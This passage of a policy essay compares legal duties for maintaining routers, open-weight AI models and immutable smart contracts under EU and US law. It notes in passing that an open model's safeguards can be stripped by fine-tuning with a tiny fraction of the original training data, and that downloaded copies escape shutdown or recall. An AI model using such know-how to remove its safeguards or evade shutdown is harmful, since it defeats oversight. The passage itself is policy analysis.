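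A year is a long time to leave a known entry point open, although buying and installing thousands of firewalls is slow. CISA acts faster when attackers are exploiting a product. In an earlier emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, it told agencies to disconnect unsupported devices instead of waiting for replacements. Other organisations can do the same, replacing ageing devices on a schedule and disconnecting unsupported ones immediately if attackers are exploiting them.

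Households have no equivalent of CISA's list, and an old router doesn't indicate that its support has ended. In Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, Tay advises people to check whether the manufacturer still supports their router and, as a rule of thumb, to replace it every four to five years. Many people keep routers for six to ten years. An internet provider that supplies its customers' routers is better placed to keep a list and send replacements.

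### Isolating and filtering what has to stay

Some devices, such as a hospital scanner or the controller of a factory machine, are too expensive or too important to replace on schedule. Their owners can limit who can reach them and what an intruder could do after getting in. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) recommends assuming that attackers will find a flaw and designing the network so that they can't do much with it. Provos himself added code to the operating system OpenBSD in 1998 that contained a flaw, which remained there for 27 years until Anthropic's Mythos found it.

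One of his main recommendations is to block all outgoing connections except those a system needs. Intruders usually have to download more tools or receive instructions after they break in, and they can't if the network blocks the connection. An old security camera, for example, might be allowed to send video to one recorder and make no other connections. Strangers on the internet then can't reach it, and an intruder who gets in from inside the building can't use it to attack other people's websites. The owner can no longer watch the camera from a phone unless the phone connects through a newer, supported device.

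Isolation doesn't work for a device that has to connect directly to the internet. An old router has to accept traffic from outside and pass it to the other devices in the house, which is why CISA's order begins with edge devices.

The remaining option is to put a supported device in front of the old one to filter out incoming traffic that matches a known attack. This suits the 54 exploits that Tay's team used, because the people who write the filter's rules can study them. It works less well against new attacks, or when encryption prevents the filter from reading the traffic. The filtering device also needs updates, and its own support will eventually end. More simply, an internet provider can block outside access to the settings pages of all its customers' routers. That protects people who don't know their router is out of date, though it also stops the few who manage their router from elsewhere.

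The same methods protect the other artifacts much less. A company can filter the inputs and outputs of its own copy of an old open-weight model, but not those of copies that others run. Nobody can put a filter in front of an immutable contract. Even if Aztec had taken down every website that led to its old contracts, the attackers would still have reached them.

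## What the law requires of those who release them

The law partly determines how long a maker must keep protecting an artifact. The European Union (EU) has begun to set minimum periods for connected devices and has rules for AI models, including open ones. For smart contracts, the best-known ruling, from an American court, favours developers who have given up control.

### Devices under the Cyber Resilience Act

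The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, wherever the maker is based. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Medical devices such as pacemakers come under separate rules.

EU law requires a manufacturer to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter life. Security updates must be free, except for some products tailor-made for a business customer.

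Five years is the minimum. The Act's preamble lists routers and microprocessors as examples of products that often last longer, and industrial control systems as lasting longer still. A company that expects its meters to run for fifteen years should therefore support them for fifteen. But the company makes that estimate itself, and it may consider how long competitors support similar products and how long suppliers support the main components. If every meter maker offers seven years, each can cite the others to justify not offering more. To counter this, national authorities are to publish average support periods, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can set a longer minimum for a type of product.

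The table shows how much the estimate matters for a meter sold in January 2028 and used for fifteen years. It also relies on a rule that each security update must remain available for at least ten years after release, or until support ends if that is later.

| | Five years of support | Fifteen years of support |
|---|---|---|
| The maker must fix new flaws until | January 2033 | January 2043 |
| Owners can still get the last update until | Up to January 2043 | Up to January 2053 |
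| Years in use without new fixes | 10 | 0 |

The ten-year rule helps someone who takes an old device out of storage, but not someone whose device has a flaw discovered after support ended. Such flaws are common, as Tay and colleagues found for routers and cameras.

The Act also does little for devices that people already own. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Act won't oblige anyone to repair the million vulnerable routers and cameras that Tay's team counted. Buyers of new products will be better informed, because the seller has to state the month and year when support ends, and the device should notify its owner on that date if it can.

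A manufacturer must warn the authorities and its customers before it goes out of business, but nobody has to take over its duties. The preamble suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code when support ends. That would help others write fixes, but owners could install them only if the device accepted firmware that the manufacturer had not signed.

### Reporting and recalling

Since September, a manufacturer has had to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the response team can warn them if the manufacturer doesn't. These duties cover products sold before the Act applied,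 and the article that creates them sets no end date.

Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that researchers found in good faith and nobody has exploited. A boot ROM flaw like those in Apple's older chips could therefore become widely known without the manufacturer having to report it. From December 2027, makers of newly sold products will have to deal with unexploited flaws too, until the support period ends.

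During that period, a manufacturer whose product falls short of the Act's security requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, "as appropriate". A flaw in a boot ROM can't be corrected, and recalling millions of phones or meters may do more harm than the flaw. The phrase "as appropriate" presumably leaves room for a milder response. The Act also lets a manufacturer explain why a requirement doesn't suit its product and reduce the risk in some other way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments. This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with physical access to the device. Continuing to sell the product is harder to justify, because under the Act new products should have no known exploitable flaws that might affect their security. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 when checkm8 became public, and a company in that position would need to show that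 other protections, like the Secure Enclave, made the flaw tolerable.

Owners can also refuse security updates. Consumer products should normally install them automatically, but users must be able to turn this off. Makers of industrial equipment need not offer automatic updates where these could interrupt operations. The manufacturer's duty is to make updates available, so some copies will stay unrepaired even when the manufacturer fully complies.

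Software makers may limit repairs to the latest version if customers can move to it for free and without paying for new hardware. A maker whose old devices have too little memory for the new version couldn't rely on this exception.

Device makers cannot avoid responsibility by giving up control. A maker that ships a product without a way to update it still has a duty to correct it, but has lost the cheapest way to do so. In the United States, CISA's order on unsupported edge devices binds the federal agencies that use them, not the makers.

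### Models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2025, these rules have applied to providers that place such models on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company does this when it supplies a model there as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. A Chinese company that offers free weights to Europeans is therefore probably covered.

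Developers of open models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. A licence with a safety condition may not qualify. For example, Z.ai requires very large companies to pass a security review before selling access to GLM-5.3.

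The exemption does not apply if the model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page states that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model. According to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks from developing, releasing or using it.

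The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the summary *GPAI models* explains. A common rule of thumb is that training takes

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations. The Deep Ignorance models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²², which is some 440 times below the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run and not what the model can do. GLM-5.3's hacking score more than doubled through further training of an existing model, and a developer could get a similar jump in a smaller model while staying under the limit. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, though it has to notice the model first.

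### What the code of practice asks before release

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how to meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning the people who will build on the model about its risks. Worst-case fine-tuning fits this approach well because it produces evidence while the developer can still decide not to release the model.

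The code is less demanding about theft. Under the code, developers should protect the weights of models with systemic risk until they publish or delete them, but a model is exempt if the public can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for an individual model, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But it has the same weakness as marginal risk, because open releases lower the protection required for other models.

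Some parts of the AI Act assume control that developers of open weights don't have. These developers must track and report serious incidents, although they can't see how people use downloaded copies. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A company can comply by shutting down its service and deleting its download page, but copies may survive, as they did when Microsoft did much the same with WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it.

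Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who retrains another company's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards takes far less. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, retraining used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, around 600 times below a one-third threshold. A person who publishes a version of a powerful model without its safeguards may therefore have no duties under these rules, and the original developer can no longer do anything about it.

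Testing before release is therefore the most valuable part of the Act for open weights. The recall power still works for hosted models and can slow the spread of newly published weights, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

### SB 1047 and American policy

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training, the model and its modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them.

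The last condition followed objections from open-source developers. Without it, nobody could have complied after publishing weights, and the bill would in effect have banned open release of the largest models. But the condition would also have made the shutdown duty weakest for openly released models, which are the hardest to stop, because a developer could have carried out a full shutdown by turning off its own servers while thousands of other people kept running the same model.

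Other parts of the bill would have limited this loophole. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models, including modified versions, from causing critical harms such as mass-casualty attacks, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. A developer that published a model's weights would have had less of a duty to shut the model down, but would still have had to consider beforehand what others might do with it.

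Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut their models down.

Federal policy has favoured open weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable rules specifically for open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged developers to release open models. The White House's 2026 framework for AI makes recommendations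 to Congress and doesn't itself impose duties on developers.

Even without such rules, the government can act against a model that a company hosts, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A similar order could not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a company that worries mainly about such orders has a reason to publish its weights, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage. The July 2026 bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. If it covered only copies under their control, it would have the same gap as SB 1047, and if it covered every copy, it would prohibit publishing those models' weights.

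China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from, has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Its rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

### Why the court ruled that Tornado Cash's contracts were not property

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because of its North Korean users. The sanctions barred Americans from using the contracts, even for otherwise lawful purposes. One of the six users who sued had donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash so that Russian hackers could not trace the donation to him.

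The Treasury was relying mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasoned in three steps:

1. Property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own.
2. Owning something requires at least some control over it, including the power to keep others out.
3. Nobody has had that power over the immutable pools since 2020, so nobody can own them.

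Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money from the pools, which illustrated the last step. The Treasury replied that its definition of property included contracts and services of any kind. The court held that these, too, had to be things someone could own. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent, but the court found that the fees came from a separate contract that its developers could change.

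The court suggested that Congress might update the law. It also indicated that a contract may be different if its developers can change it, since they could disconnect it to comply with sanctions. The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

### The incentive to give up control

Under this reasoning, developers can shield a contract from these sanctions by permanently giving up control of it. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025), by two lawyers at the firm Katten, warns that adding an upgrade path may allow the Treasury to sanction the contract again. Developers therefore have to weigh the ability to repair a flaw against the risk of sanctions.

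A pause may create the same risk, although the court did not decide this. The court treated the power to exclude others as essential to ownership, and a person who can pause a contract can temporarily keep everyone out. Even the mildest safety control described earlier could therefore make a contract someone's property. If so, a pause that expires, like Balancer's, would also limit how long the contract is exposed to sanctions, which gives developers another reason to choose a short period.

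Users may pay for this legal protection, as Tornado Cash's do now that nobody can repair its weakened cryptography.

Wyoming and Tennessee let decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members govern them through smart contracts, register as legal entities. According to Bloomberg Law, both states require the organisation's contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". An organisation that makes its contracts upgradable to gain legal recognition may lose its protection from sanctions.

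### Developers can still go to prison

The ruling protected the contracts but not the people who wrote them. In the summer of 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The jurors could not agree on two other charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate the 1977 sanctions law, according to a law firm's summary (Willkie, 2025).

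Prosecutors want to try Storm again on those two charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set the new trial for April 26, 2027, and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. The conviction may therefore not survive, but giving up control of the contract in 2020 did not protect Storm from prosecution.

The government complained, among other things, that the founders had not added controls against money laundering, although they knew criminals were using the service. After 2020 nobody could add such controls to the pools. The founders could have put checks on the website, but hackers could have bypassed it and used the contracts directly. The founders could also have kept control of the pools until they had solved the problem. Blaming someone for not using a power that no longer exists seems unfair,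 but less so if they chose to destroy it knowing what criminals might do.

Congress has considered giving developers more protection. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, would shield open-source developers from liability as money transmitters if they do not hold users' money (Particle News, *Clarity Act Misses July 4 Goal*, 2026). Developer protections were still among the unresolved issues in August (Syracuse, Boehm and colleagues, *Cloture Filed on CLARITY Act Motion to Proceed*, 2026). The bill needed 60 votes to move forward in the Senate, and on September 15 it suffered "a stinging defeat" (Nam, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, 2026). It had still not passed in mid-November, when Daodu assessed its chances of passing before January (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

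Such protection would give developers another reason to give up control. Someone with an unrestricted admin key can take all the money in a contract, so a court might well decide that this person holds that money. Developers who want to be sure of protection would have to give up the key or limit it so that it can never move deposits. Limiting the key is much better for users, and lawmakers could encourage it by stating that the power to pause a contract or block a hostile upgrade does not count as holding users' money.

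### Whether control raises or lowers legal exposure

The same decision can have opposite legal effects for different artifacts.

| | If the releaser keeps control | If the releaser gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Device**, EU | Lower exposure, because the maker can repair flaws as the law requires | Higher exposure, because recall may be the only remedy left |
| **Model without systemic risk**, EU | Full documentation duties | Slightly fewer duties, if the licence is open |
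| **Model with systemic risk**, EU | Duties that the developer can continue to meet after release | The same duties, some of which it can no longer carry out |
| **Hosted or open-weight model**, US | The government can order the developer to stop the service | An order cannot reach copies already downloaded |
| **Smart contract**, US sanctions | Higher exposure, because the contract may count as property | Lower exposure, at least where *Van Loon* applies |
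| **Smart contract**, US criminal law | Possible liability for running the service | Still possible liability for earlier conduct or a remaining role |

European law imposes duties on a maker for putting a product on the market, so the maker can't escape them by making the product impossible to change. The ruling in *Van Loon* depends on who has control now, which rewards developers for having no control. This difference is partly accidental, because the judges in *Van Loon* were interpreting the word "property" in a 1977 law, not deciding how developers ought to behave.

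Lawmakers could remove much of the bad incentive by requiring releasers to justify giving up control separately. Before publishing weights or destroying an admin key, the releaser would have to show what it had tested and why nobody would need to intervene later. The AI Act already comes close to this for models with systemic risk. For a smart contract, the evidence might include proofs, a cap on deposits and a period in which stronger AI models searched the final code and found no vulnerabilities.

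The main objection is that volunteers write much of the world's open-source software and may stop publishing if they can be held responsible for strangers' crimes. This concern is justified for small projects, whose authors can't afford lawyers or months of testing. A law could exempt them by applying only to releases above a certain level of risk, such as contracts that hold more than $10 million or models that exceed a set score in worst-case tests. It would also have to judge releasers by what they could reasonably have known on release day. Otherwise, careful testing would not make developers any safer from prosecution, and they would have no legal reason to do it.
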